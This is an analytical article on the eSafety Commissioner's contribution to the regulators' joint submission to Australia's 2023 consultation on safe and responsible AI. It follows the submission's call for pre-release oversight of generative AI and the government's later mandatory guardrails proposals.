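# The eSafety Commissioner's submission to Australia's 2023 Safe and Responsible AI consultation

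## What was the submission, and who wrote it?

The eSafety Commissioner's submission to Australia's 2023 consultation on safe and responsible AI is part of a longer document signed by four regulators. The eSafety Commissioner is Australia's independent national regulator for online safety, and "eSafety" is the office's name for both the commissioner and the agency. The other three signatories are responsible for competition and consumer law, broadcasting and communications, and privacy. All four belong to the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), and in July 2023 they responded under the forum's name to a discussion paper from the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR).

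DP-REG's members set it up in March 2022 to share information and coordinate their work on digital platforms. It is not itself a regulator, and each member keeps its own legislation and powers. After a short common position, the joint submission covers the regulators' fields in turn: consumer protection, competition, media, privacy and online safety (paragraphs 4.50 to 4.66).

The four agencies did not record who drafted which passage. But eSafety's staff very probably wrote the online safety paragraphs, which deal with eSafety's own powers, research and plans, and in one place switch from "eSafety" to "us". All four agency heads signed the whole submission: eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant; Gina Cass-Gottlieb, chair of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC); Nerida O'Loughlin, chair of the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA); and Angelene Falk, then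 the Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner. They therefore all put their names to eSafety's part, including the idea it raised of regulating AI products before their release.

The regulators cite a newspaper report of 13 July 2023, so they must have finished the text in the second half of that month. They did not publicise it until 11 September, when DP-REG (2023) issued a short communiqué listing the four members and summarising their common position.

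### Whether eSafety also filed on its own

eSafety almost certainly did not make a separate submission to the consultation. Its *Submissions* page has two entries for July 2023, one for a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into generative AI in schools and one for the DP-REG joint submission to DISR. In *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*, a letter to a state parliamentary committee dated 20 October 2023, Commissioner Inman Grant listed eSafety's contributions to federal AI policy. Inman Grant described the schools submission as eSafety's own, but for the DISR consultation mentioned only "a joint submission" with the three other members of DP-REG.

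eSafety's conduct in the next round points the same way. In September 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails, a set of duties for companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI, and this time the office filed twice. DP-REG (2024) sent a joint letter that left the substance of the guardrails to its members' individual submissions, and eSafety duly wrote one. In eSafety's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the office looked back at the 2023 consultation and referred only to the submission that DP-REG had made.

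The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), by contrast, signed the joint submission and also filed its own (OAIC 2023), dated 18 August 2023, two weeks after the consultation had closed. The OAIC described its paper as complementing the "separate joint submission" of DP-REG. The joint submission directs readers of its privacy paragraphs to the OAIC's paper for more detail, but its online safety paragraphs contain no similar reference.

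None of this completely rules out a separate eSafety submission. The office updates its list of submissions only "periodically", and DISR did not publish everything it received. The law firm HSF Kramer (2023) counted 448 published submissions out of more than 500. One of the unpublished submissions could be a confidential one from eSafety, but eSafety would then have had to leave it out of its own list, a letter to a parliamentary committee and its 2024 submission to DISR.

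### The discussion paper

Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, released *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* on 1 June 2023, together with a scientific report on generative AI from the National Science and Technology Council. ChatGPT had been public for about six months. In *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic called the task "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with" and said the government wanted to know whether Australia's existing safeguards were fit for purpose.

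DISR wanted to find gaps in existing governance and hear what might fill them, from binding regulation to technical standards and business practices, according to the description of its paper on APO, an online library of policy documents. It had not drafted a law. The paper did not cover the labour market, national security, intellectual property or purely military uses. *Mind the Gap* (2023), a summary by the law firm Cornwalls, reproduces all 20 consultation questions. Two of them were closely relevant to what eSafety could contribute. In question 2, DISR asked which risks from AI fell outside Australia's existing regulatory approaches. In question 20, it asked whether a risk-based approach should be voluntary or mandatory, and whether it should apply to developers of AI systems, organisations that deploy them, or both.

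Seven of the 20 questions concerned that risk-based approach, under which a system's obligations grow with the harm it could do. The summary in Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Calculated risk* (2023), by another law firm, sets out the department's "possible draft", which sorted AI uses by how serious and how reversible their effects were:

- low risk, where impacts are limited, reversible or brief
- medium risk, where impacts are ongoing and difficult to reverse
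- high risk, where impacts are systemic, irreversible or perpetual.

The duties would be stricter at higher tiers. Impact assessments, for example, could range from a basic self-assessment to a review by independent experts, and monitoring could range from internal checks to external audits. The draft also included notices telling people when AI materially affects them, human sign-off on certain high-risk decisions, explanations of AI decisions, and staff training. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, then still a bill, the draft had no category of banned uses, though the department asked whether there should be one.

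DISR's two examples of high risk were surgical robots and self-driving cars that make decisions in real time. In both, the risk is that a system fails while being used for its intended purpose. Much of what eSafety deals with instead involves people deliberately using general-purpose tools to hurt others, with the tools working as built. In question 19, the department asked how a risk-based approach might apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models, but it did not propose an answer.

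In *Responsible AI in Australia* (2023), its public call for views, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources extended the deadline from 26 July to 4 August. By its final count, the department received more than 500 submissions, over 20% of them from individuals, while another 345 people attended a virtual town hall and more than 200 attended roundtables. HSF Kramer's sample of respondents included Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI, National Australia Bank and several university centres. Most of that sample favoured a risk-based approach in general terms but disagreed about almost everything else, including how to define AI. The regulators' paper was one of the few submissions from bodies that already enforced law against the harms in question.

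The regulators described the laws they already administered, how those laws applied to AI and where they might fall short. In effect, they answered question 2 at length instead of working through all 20 questions. Readers need to know what eSafety could and could not do in July 2023 to follow its part of that answer.

### What eSafety could do in 2023

eSafety's main powers come from the Online Safety Act 2021. Under some of them it deals with individual pieces of content after a complaint. Under others it deals with the way a company runs its service.

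There are four complaints schemes, which cover:

- class 1 and class 2 material
- intimate images produced or shared without the subject's consent
- cyberbullying material aimed at a child
- cyber abuse material aimed at an adult.

Class 1 is the most serious category of content in the Act and includes child sexual exploitation material and terrorist and violent extremist content. Class 2 includes pornography. The two terms follow Australia's classification scheme for films, games and publications. Broadly, class 1 covers content the scheme would refuse to classify, and class 2 covers content it would restrict to adults.

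These definitions depend on what the content is, not on how someone made it. An AI-generated image of child sexual abuse is class 1 material just as a photograph would be, and an AI-generated sexual image of a real adult can fall under the intimate image scheme. In either case, eSafety can support the person who complains and help to get the content removed. The victim of a deepfake therefore does not need to wait for a new law about AI. But the scheme starts to work only once someone reports an existing image, and it covers the image, not the software that produced it.

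The Act's other tools concern companies' systems and processes. One is the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a government statement of the reasonable steps that social media, messaging and other online services should take to keep users safe. eSafety can send a company a notice requiring it to report on those steps. Between August 2022 and the joint submission, it sent 13 notices, each with questions about the use of AI tools to detect illegal and harmful material. A company must answer a notice, but the consequence the regulators named for not meeting the Expectations themselves was a published statement of non-compliance, so the pressure to meet them is mostly reputational.

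Industry codes and standards go further. Industry associations draft a code for their section of the online industry, and eSafety registers it if it offers the community appropriate safeguards. If it does not, eSafety can write a binding standard instead. The Act divides the industry into eight sections, and in mid-2023 the first round of codes was unfinished. eSafety had registered five codes in June that required companies to take adequate steps against child sexual abuse material, pro-terror material and other seriously harmful content. These were due to take effect on 16 December. eSafety had rejected two drafts, one for "relevant electronic services" (chiefly messaging) and one for "designated internet services" (a broad class of other websites and apps), and planned to write standards for both. It had not yet decided on the code for search engines.

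Reset.Tech Australia campaigns for tighter platform regulation. Its *OSA Review Submission* describes the Act's systemic schemes as voluntary or "at best co-regulatory", and argues that platforms can simply ignore them. That criticism is fair for the Expectations but much less fair for the codes and standards, which contain mandatory obligations. The criticism that industry writes the first draft of the codes is still valid.

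### Safety by Design

eSafety also runs a programme with no basis in its enforcement powers. It began developing Safety by Design in 2018, so that companies would consider user safety while they built a product, "rather than retrofitting safety considerations" after users had come to harm, as eSafety (2019) put it. The programme consists of principles, free risk assessment tools and good practice guidance. There are three principles: service provider responsibility, user empowerment and autonomy, and transparency and accountability. eSafety explains the first of them as meaning that the burden of safety should never fall solely on the user.

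Safety by Design has influenced the regulator more than its informal status might suggest. Howell (2026), in *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World*, a sceptical commentary on Australian policy, treats it as the principle behind the office's scope and culture. In the joint submission, eSafety recommended it for all AI products and services, from the earliest stages of design.

However, a company that ignores Safety by Design breaks no law. The regulators said the programme "is not enforceable through eSafety's legislative powers". This is a serious limitation for generative models, because the developer chooses the training data, which requests the model should refuse and whether to watermark its output before the public uses the model. Complaints schemes apply much later. If a developer has trained an image generator on abusive material, eSafety can act against the pictures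 users make with it, one complaint at a time, while the generator continues to produce more.

eSafety wrote that it had "somewhat limited ability" to require safety measures during development, because its options "generally only apply" once a technology is available to Australians. The qualifiers "somewhat" and "generally" are accurate, because a binding industry code can influence how a company builds its next feature. eSafety had just asked the industry associations to redraft the search engine code to cover the generative AI features that search companies were proposing to add. It could do this only because search engines were already a regulated section of the industry with a code under negotiation.

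## What did it say about generative AI, and what did it ask for?

The online safety paragraphs begin with the harm people can do with generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. DP-REG named three misuses:

- realistic synthetic images of child sexual abuse
- deepfake videos that put people in sexually explicit scenes without their consent, or show them doing other things they never did
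- convincing messages and posts, produced in bulk, to bully, abuse or manipulate someone, including by grooming children or starting a "pile on" against a victim.

eSafety presented these as things the technology made possible, not as a record of complaints. It gave no figures for how often they had happened, and the only source it cited was a 2022 journal article on deepfakes.

### Did existing law already cover AI-made content?

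eSafety's answer was yes, provided the content met the legal definitions. It wrote that its four complaints schemes "capture AI-generated images, text, audio, and other content" that does so.

This is well founded for images. The Online Safety Act (Australian Government, 2021) defines an intimate image as one that depicts "or appears to depict" a person's private parts or private activity, whether or not it has been altered. The eSafety Commissioner's *Image Based Abuse Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2024) lists deepfakes as an example. In October 2023 eSafety sued a man under the Act over deepfake intimate images of several high-profile Australian women, and in September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500 plus costs for posting them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning deepfake image-based abuse on online platforms*.

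The claim is weaker for text. Cyberbullying material must be likely to seriously threaten, intimidate, harass or humiliate a particular child. Grooming messages are often friendly, so many would not meet this definition, though grooming is a police matter anyway. Cyber abuse material must be menacing, harassing or offensive, and a reasonable person must think its author probably intended serious harm to a particular adult. A pile-on of a thousand machine-written posts might contain no post that meets this test. The proviso about legal definitions therefore matters most for the third misuse on eSafety's list.

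### What eSafety was asking of companies in July 2023

eSafety then turned to its powers over companies' systems. In December 2022 it had published a summary of the first seven responses to its 13 reporting notices under the Basic Online Safety Expectations. Asking companies how safe their generative AI features were was something it "could" do in future.

The five codes eSafety had registered covered social media, app stores, hosting, internet access and equipment. In discussing them, DP-REG mentioned AI as a way to automatically detect "known" abuse material, which investigators have already identified and verified. This helps against old images that people keep sharing, but not against newly generated images that no one has identified yet.

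eSafety's reasons for rejecting two other drafts had little to do with generative AI. In the June 2023 decision, the eSafety Commissioner objected that file storage services such as iCloud would not have to look for known child abuse material, and neither would email and some partially encrypted messaging services. But one of the rejected drafts was for "designated internet services", the broad class of websites and apps to which a standalone image generator would normally belong. In the joint submission, eSafety said it would consider AI-generated class 1 material, such as deepfake child sexual abuse, when it wrote the standards to replace those drafts.

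eSafety sent back the search engine code because generative AI had made it out of date before it could take effect. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety summary Internet search engine service providers* (2023), the industry associations submitted a first draft in November 2022 and a revised one on 31 March 2023. On 31 May, eSafety told them it was reserving its decision and gave them four weeks to produce a new version.

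### The six Safety by Design measures

eSafety also described its research and education work, including plans to ask young people about algorithms in a 2024 survey. Its most specific advice, though, was for AI companies. Drawing on recent consultations with experts, it suggested six measures that Safety by Design "could include" for AI. It gave each measure only a line. In practice they would involve roughly the following:

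| Measure | What a developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Clean, high-quality training data | Check where the data comes from and remove illegal and exploitative material before training |
| Policies and processes against harmful output | Set rules for users, refuse requests that break them and screen what the model produces |
| Watermarks and detection tools | Mark the model's output so that software can recognise it as AI-made |
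| Evaluation for diverse user groups | Test how each feature could harm different groups, such as children, and reduce the risks found |
| Reporting, triage and escalation | Give people a way to report harm, and have staff who can sort reports and pass on urgent ones |
| System and model cards | Publish documents on how the system works, what it was tested for and where it fails |

Most of this work has to start before release. Training data is the clearest case, because a developer who finds abuse material in it after launch may have to retrain the model. Only the reporting system depends mainly on people already using the product.

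The measures also differ in whom they help. A watermark can help investigators tell a synthetic picture from a photograph of a real child who needs rescuing. It does much less for someone whose colleagues are passing around a fake nude of them, since the picture can humiliate them even if everyone knows it is fake. The measure that stops the model from producing the picture helps that person most.

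### What paragraph 4.64 asked for

After these recommendations, eSafety acknowledged that it could not enforce Safety by Design and that its powers mostly began after release. This is because the Act allows codes and standards to regulate the activity of providing a service "so far as" the company provides it to people in Australia. A company that is still training a model has usually not started providing it to people there.

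eSafety's request to the government followed: "Consideration should be given to the need for ex ante regulatory oversight". Ex ante regulation applies before harm occurs, and eSafety wanted it to apply early enough that effective guardrails would exist before the public release of a technology.

The request in paragraph 4.64 is mild. eSafety asked the government to consider whether earlier oversight was needed, so a government that considered the idea and rejected it would still have done what eSafety asked. eSafety did not ask for a law making Safety by Design compulsory, or propose that any of the six measures become a legal duty. It also left open who would do the overseeing, which products they would check, and whether they could stop a release.

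The joint format does not fully explain this caution, because elsewhere in the same document the ACCC said it "continues to recommend" a legal obligation on businesses to supply safe consumer products and services, whether or not AI is involved. But the ACCC was repeating an established position, while eSafety was raising a newer idea and had a review of its own Act coming up.

### An example: an app that makes fake nudes

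A hypothetical case illustrates the gap eSafety described. An overseas company releases an app that turns a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude. A man in Australia uploads a photo of a colleague, saves the result and a week later sends it to a group chat. eSafety's options in July 2023 were as follows.

**The intimate image scheme** prohibited posting an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, but not making one, so the man had not broken this rule during the first week. Once he sent the picture to the chat, he could face a civil penalty, and eSafety could order him, the chat service and any company hosting the image to remove it, normally within 24 hours. eSafety could arguably send the app a removal notice too, because the Act treats material as "provided" on a service if the service delivers it to even one user. But the colleague would first have to learn of the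 picture and complain, and the notice would cover only that picture.

**The bullying and abuse schemes** could also lead to the picture's removal if it met the definitions described above. eSafety could order a platform to remove it only after someone had complained to the platform and given it 48 hours to act. Neither scheme would affect how the app worked.

If the person in the picture were a child, the image could be class 1 material, and eSafety could order its removal without a complaint from the victim. eSafety could also make app stores withdraw an app, but the Act limits that power to apps that facilitate the *posting* of class 1 material on another service, and eSafety could use it only if companies had ignored removal notices in the previous 12 months. The power might well not cover an app that makes pictures and leaves the posting to its users. If a picture of an adult counted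 as class 2, eSafety could order its removal only if the service operated from Australia or the material was hosted there.

The Australian Government's *Online Safety (Basic Online Safety Expectations) Determination 2022* (2022) applied the **Basic Online Safety Expectations** to designated internet services "of any kind", so they would have covered the app. eSafety could make the company report on its safety measures. The report had to cover at least six months, and the app could have produced many pictures by then. The company could be fined for refusing to answer, but if it answered that it did nothing, eSafety's remedy was to publish a statement saying so.

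The standard for apps and websites did not exist yet. eSafety said it planned for the standard to deal with class 1 material, which would help with pictures of children but not with most pictures of adults. The Act did offer a possible route to earlier action. Its examples of what a code or standard may contain include a procedure for telling eSafety about new services that could endanger children. But the example refers to children who use the service, and a child shown in a fake nude is usually not a user.

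eSafety could write binding rules for service providers, but only on matters already listed in separate legislative rules. It could also ask the Federal Court to shut down a service, but only if the company had broken the Act's rules on class 1 and class 2 material, codes or standards at least twice in a year and the service posed a significant risk to the community. Ignoring removal notices about adults' intimate images would not count as one of those breaches.

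eSafety could therefore do quite a lot about the picture and very little about the app. No power let it check the product before launch, which is the gap paragraph 4.64 describes. But there was a second gap that the paragraph does not mention: even after launch, no rule in the Act clearly prohibited a company from supplying a tool for making fake nudes of adults.

Earlier oversight would not easily have closed either gap in this case. Safety by Design assumes that the developer wants to prevent abuse, but this product is made for abuse. A small overseas company that ignores removal notices would probably not submit its app for approval either. Ex ante rules would be more likely to work on the larger developers whose image models such apps may be built on, or on the app stores that distribute them. The regulators had already noted that algorithms and code "may be stored in other jurisdictions",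 where Australian agencies would find them hard to inspect.

### Existing laws or a new AI regime?

In paragraph 3.3, all four regulators said the government should consider strengthening existing frameworks before considering a separate regime for AI. A request for pre-release oversight could look like a request for such a regime.

The two paragraphs are compatible. Paragraph 3.3 sets out an order for trying options and does not rule out a new regime. In paragraph 4.64, eSafety asked for earlier oversight without saying which law should provide it, and referred to "technology" in general. Two paragraphs later, it pointed to the coming independent review of the Online Safety Act as a chance to consider whether the Act suited AI. The obvious way to satisfy both was to amend that Act so that some duties applied during development.

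Still, this would have been a bigger change than the word "strengthened" implies. The Act regulates services that people in Australia can already use, and a developer that only sells its model to other companies may not provide one. The regulators also differed somewhat in emphasis. In the privacy paragraphs, they warned that detailed, technology-specific rules can be rigid and leave gaps. That is an argument against a long list of AI safety requirements, but not against a general duty to assess risks before launch. When DP-REG (2023) publicised the submission in September, its summary emphasised existing frameworks. DISR could reasonably have read the submission as advice to be slow to create a new AI law.

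### Reset.Tech's objection

Reset.Tech Australia, the campaign group that later criticised the Online Safety Act's codes, was much less willing to accept voluntary measures. The first recommendation in its *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023), written for the same consultation, was to avoid voluntary and co-regulatory models altogether. Co-regulation here means that industry drafts the rules and a regulator approves them.

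Reset.Tech wanted regulators to write the rules from the start. Its main evidence was eSafety's experience. Industry had proposed safety standards below international best practice, eSafety had rejected the first drafts, and repeated drafting had taken up everyone's time without preventing any harm. Reset.Tech also cited a December 2022 poll of 1,502 adults in which only 21% trusted the social media industry to write its own codes.

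The argument about delay is strong. eSafety had been working with industry on the codes since mid-2021, and the first five would not take effect until December 2023. The search engine code shows how technology can change before a slow process finishes. But Reset.Tech went too far in concluding that these arrangements were no more protective than no regulation. eSafety had refused to register weak drafts and was about to write two standards itself, and the Commissioner could seek penalties of nearly $700,000 a day for continuing breaches of a code or standard. Reset.Tech also counted six accepted codes when there were five, because the search code was still undecided.

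The objection is more damaging to Safety by Design, which has no such backstop. The two bodies agreed about the facts, since eSafety itself said it could not enforce the programme, but they responded differently. Reset.Tech concluded that AI companies needed mandatory rules, including a category of unacceptable risk, while eSafety asked the government to consider the need for earlier oversight. Reset.Tech also thought it dangerous to treat AI policy only as a matter of harmful content, because it saw such content as a result of market concentration and poor business practices. That criticism would apply to eSafety's paragraphs alone, but less to the whole joint submission, which also covers competition, consumer law and privacy.

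### The August 2023 position statement

In the joint submission, eSafety mentioned that it was drafting a paper on generative AI. It published the paper in August 2023 as a "tech trends position statement". eSafety's web page for the paper lists topics including the life cycle of generative AI, regulatory challenges, good practice and advice for users.

The eSafety Commissioner's *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI* adds to the six measures in the submission. It recommends properly resourced safety teams, age checks, consent for data collection, regular evaluation, third-party audits and "red-teaming and violet-teaming before deployment". In red-teaming, testers try to make a system produce harmful results. In violet-teaming, they also look for ways to use the technology to defend against those harms. Pre-release testing and outside audits come closer than anything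 in the July list to the kind of oversight envisaged in paragraph 4.64, but companies could ignore these recommendations too.

Commissioner Inman Grant also warned, more sharply than eSafety had in its submission to DISR, that relying only on regulation after the fact could lead to "a huge game of whack-a-troll".

In the announcement, though not in the statement itself, Inman Grant said that "this month" eSafety had received its first reports of sexually explicit content that students had generated with AI to bully other students. These reports came only weeks after eSafety had described such misuse to DISR as a possibility. It had already received complaints about synthetic child abuse images and a small but growing number about deepfake pornography.

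## Did it shape the January 2024 response and the mandatory guardrails proposals?

The government's proposals came to resemble eSafety's advice quite closely, but there is little sign that the joint submission was the reason. In its interim response of 17 January 2024, the government accepted that Australian law did too little to prevent harm from AI. In September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory guardrails, some of which would have applied before a product's release. Many other organisations had asked for similar things, and when DISR cited eSafety's work in 2024, it cited documents other than the submission.

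### Where the interim response agrees with the submission

The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) has five main points in common with the regulators' paper.

| Point | Regulators, July 2023 | Government, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | eSafety had few powers before release and asked the government to consider earlier oversight | Existing laws probably prevent too little harm, so it would consider mandatory guardrails |
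| Testing | Companies should test features for risks to different groups of users | It would consult on internal and external testing, before and after release |
| Watermarking | Companies could mark AI output so that software can detect it | It would work with industry on voluntary labelling and watermarking |
| Existing law | Strengthen current frameworks before considering a separate AI regime | It would use existing requirements where it could, and either amend laws or write a new one |
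| Online Safety Act | Use the coming review to ask whether the Act suits AI | It listed the review among its work to strengthen the law |

The government and eSafety agree most closely on prevention. The government wrote that "existing laws likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", which is a broader version of eSafety's complaint about its own Act. The government also used the term "ex ante" and explained that such rules would apply early, particularly when systems are being designed.

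But DISR attributed the call for ex ante rules to "many submissions". Some submitters had proposed licences for high-risk development or outright bans on certain uses, which went much further than asking the government to consider the need for oversight. CPRC, a consumer policy research centre, wanted a general safety provision that would make companies responsible for the safety of their data-driven products, and Reset.Tech Australia wanted mandatory rules. DISR would have had good reason to write the same passage even if the regulators had sent it nothing.

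Testing and watermarking had another obvious source. In October 2023 the US president ordered standards for testing AI before public release and guidance on watermarking, and the Australian government summarised that order in its response. The government's own ideas on testing were tougher than eSafety's July list because they included checks by independent experts and continuing audits. It was more cautious about watermarking, agreeing only to consider the merits of a voluntary scheme for high-risk settings.

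The government only partly agreed with the regulators about existing law. The regulators wanted to put current frameworks first, while the government left open both strengthening existing laws and passing new ones. It reported that industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws and that consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones, so the regulators' position was closer to industry's.

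The weakest evidence of influence is that eSafety and the government were both interested in the Online Safety Act review, since the law already required one. The review's terms of reference included generative AI, as eSafety had suggested, but alongside many other topics.

### Who got the credit

The government does not name eSafety or DP-REG when it describes the submissions or its plans in the interim response, at least in the plain-text copy kept by AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents. According to AGORA, its copies may omit footnotes, so the official version could still cite either body in a footnote.

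The government did credit other submitters. It quoted UNICEF and an insurance technology association, and it based a diagram of the AI life cycle on the submission from ADM+S, a university research centre for automated decision-making. Campbell (2024) announced the centre's citation two days later in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*. The regulators' request had also drawn press attention. SmartCompany, a business news site, quoted paragraph 4.64 and explained it as a question about regulating AI before it reached the market.

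The lack of credit proves little, because eSafety had other ways to advise the government. In October 2024 eSafety described itself as a "contributing member" of the cross-government work on safe AI, so its staff may have made the same points in meetings. This also makes it very hard to separate the submission's effect from that of everything else the office told DISR.

The government's wording is slightly more informative. The government referred to AI that is "secure by design", a cyber security term, but did not mention Safety by Design, eSafety's main recommendation to AI companies. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, the press release for the interim response, Husic came closer to eSafety's language by asking for safe thinking to be "baked in early", but that phrase is common enough that many people who had never read the submission could have used it.

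### Why "legitimate" uses were a poor fit

The government repeatedly said it was targeting AI in "legitimate" high-risk settings. It did not define "legitimate", but its examples included health models trained on unrepresentative data and opaque systems for screening job applicants. In both cases, an organisation is using AI for a lawful purpose but could seriously harm people by accident.

Guardrails suit that kind of case, because a hospital wants its software to work and will normally test it if the law requires testing. They would do little about an app built to make fake nudes, which is not a legitimate use.

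The government counted forms of deliberate abuse such as deepfake pornography and AI-generated cyber-abuse among the "domain-specific" risks, which arise where AI meets an existing harm or body of law. To address this abuse, it relied mainly on eSafety's industry codes, the two standards eSafety was writing and the review of the Online Safety Act. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources confirmed this division of labour in *Online Safety Act Review* (2024), its June submission to that review. The department called online harms "a key domain-specific risk" and noted that each portfolio was responsible for its own legislation, although it would coordinate the work itself.

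This made sense for removing content, which eSafety already handled, but less sense for developing models. The same image model can produce advertisements and fake nudes, and its developer chooses the training data once for both. If one department wrote rules for legitimate uses and another dealt with abuse, each might leave regulating the developer to the other.

The government said it would consider specific obligations for general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks, and for the most advanced, or "frontier", models. These obligations could avoid this problem by applying to a model regardless of how people used it.

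### The September 2024 proposals

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources developed its proposals with a temporary group of 12 experts from industry, universities and the law. It published them in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a proposals paper with the same main title as the 2023 discussion paper. Under the proposals, AI could count as high-risk in two ways.

A system could be high-risk because of its intended or foreseeable uses. The organisation developing or deploying it would consider possible harm to:

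- individuals' human rights
- individuals' physical or mental health or safety
- individuals' legal position or reputation, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law.

It would then weigh how severe and extensive the harm could be. DISR preferred these principles to a fixed list because a list might catch harmless systems and miss new ones, but it asked for views on both. It also asked whether Australia should ban any uses completely.

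A model could also be high-risk simply because it was general-purpose. DISR reasoned that nobody can foresee everything such a model might do, and that by the time a harm becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. It therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, and its examples included the image generator DALL-E and the video generator Sora. This addressed eSafety's concerns much better than the interim response had, because the developer of a large image model would have had duties even when people used the model illegitimately.

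The ten guardrails would have required organisations to:

1. publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for complying
2. identify risks and reduce them
3. secure the system and manage the quality and origin of its data
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure people can oversee the system and step in
6. tell users about AI decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content
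7. give people affected by the system a way to challenge it
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records so that outsiders can check compliance
10. assess and certify compliance before release, and repeat the assessment periodically.

Several of the proposed guardrails would have turned eSafety's voluntary measures into duties. Guardrail 3 would have banned child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent from training data. Guardrail 6 would have required companies to make their best efforts to ensure that people or software could detect AI-generated output. Guardrail 8 would have required developers to describe a model's data, capabilities and limits, much as a model card does.

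Guardrails 4 and 10 also settled some of what eSafety had left open in 2023. They would have required a company to test a high-risk product and show that it complied with the rules before putting it on the market. But DISR had not decided whether the developer, an outside body or a regulator should carry out the assessment. Oversight would be much weaker if developers certified their own products than if a regulator certified them.

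### How much came from eSafety?

DISR said it had drawn particularly on the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Those two sources explain most of the guardrails' resemblance to eSafety's list. DISR gave no source for the rule against abuse material in training data, so that rule is the most likely to have come from eSafety's advice, though it is fairly obvious and DISR could have arrived at it independently.

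The footnotes are better evidence. DISR twice cited eSafety's August 2023 position statement on generative AI, once when discussing synthetic child abuse material and once for its list of ways to reduce online safety risks. It also credited eSafety with proposing explicit preventive duties for AI under existing law and used eSafety's codes and standards as a case study. In the main text, it cited 2023 submissions from the Australian Human Rights Commission and Women with Disabilities Australia, but not DP-REG's.

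By 2024, eSafety's work was clearly informing DISR's thinking. The work DISR cited was more detailed than the joint submission or already binding on companies.

### Three ways to make the guardrails law

DISR also had to decide which law would contain the guardrails. It offered three options and was frank about the weaknesses of each.

| Option | How it would work | Main weakness, according to DISR |
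|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain-specific | Departments add the guardrails to their own laws | Pre-release duties would be possible only where existing laws allow them, and rules would vary by sector |
| 2. Framework law | A new law defines high-risk AI and the guardrails, and other laws are amended to bring them into force | Existing regulators' powers might not reach developers |
| 3. AI Act | A new law imposes the guardrails directly, with an independent AI regulator | It could overlap with existing laws, and the regulator would take time and money to set up |

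The consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reported that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October. eSafety's was noticeably firmer than its 2023 submission, and in it the office said that it "supports having mandatory guardrails for AI".

eSafety broadly accepted the principles for high-risk AI but thought that two kinds of harm might slip through. The first was harm to psychological and emotional safety, which it did not think the phrase "physical or mental health or safety" fully covered. It gave the example of coercive control, in which an abuser uses AI as one means of dominating a partner, and also mentioned simulated assaults in immersive virtual environments. A generous reading of "mental health" might cover much of this. But a company assessing its own product has little reason to read the phrase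 generously, and a victim can be frightened and controlled without having a diagnosable illness.

The second was the harm done by services that make fake nudes. eSafety understood the proposals to treat these mainly as a risk to society, and wanted companies to also assess the risk they posed to individuals' rights, safety and legal position. This is a good point, because the maker of one small app could plausibly argue that its product had little effect on Australian society, but could not easily say the same about the person in the picture. Even so, a ban might have suited these services better than self-assessment. eSafety did not ask for one in its reply, although DISR had invited suggestions.

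### Why the regulators preferred a framework law

eSafety and its three fellow regulators supported option 2 "in principle". In their joint letter, DP-REG argued that a law about one technology might not keep up with AI, and that a standalone regulator could duplicate existing rules. They also worried that people might not know when or how to complain to such a regulator, since they often cannot tell whether a company has used AI to make a decision. In its own submission, eSafety added that a separate Act could confuse industry and increase the burden of regulation.

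The regulators attached conditions to their support, including broad common definitions, easier sharing of information between regulators and more technical training. Their most important condition was that each regulator enforce the guardrails in its own field and in its own way. eSafety wanted the government to treat AI as part of online safety, because a fake nude does much the same harm whether it is made with AI or older software.

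The argument about duplication is the strongest of these, because an AI regulator and eSafety could easily have asked the same company for similar reports on the same image generator. DISR's partial answer was to let an existing law take precedence wherever its protections were at least as strong. The argument about keeping up with technology is weaker, because a framework law would also have to define AI and would become outdated in much the same way. The regulators also had an institutional interest in the outcome, since a new AI regulator would have moved into fields where they were already active.

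In 2023, eSafety had complained that it lacked power over AI systems before their release. Option 2, the framework law it preferred, could have left that gap open unless Parliament also amended the Online Safety Act. DISR warned that a framework law would be limited by the powers in existing Acts, and so might not apply to developers at all.

### The case for an AI Act

The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN), which represents phone and internet users, instead supported option 3. DISR's own analysis contains a strong case for that option. An AI Act would apply directly to developers, give the whole economy one set of definitions and make enforcement more consistent. Its regulator could build technical expertise and share it with other regulators.

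Under option 2, by contrast, the guardrails would have legal force in a sector only once that sector's law was amended to refer to them. If amendments to the Online Safety Act stalled, eSafety could not enforce the guardrails, however well drafted they were.

Option 3 was the more direct way to close the gap eSafety had identified. Option 2 could have worked nearly as well if the government had changed the Online Safety Act at the same time, and it would have kept online safety decisions with the people who knew the subject. The choice depended largely on whether one trusted the government to complete both reforms.

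### The guardrails are dropped

The government chose neither, and its National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025, dropped the mandatory guardrails. The government's main reason was that Australia already had strong laws, most of which apply whatever technology a company uses. Existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields, and a new AI Safety Institute would help them monitor and respond to emerging risks.

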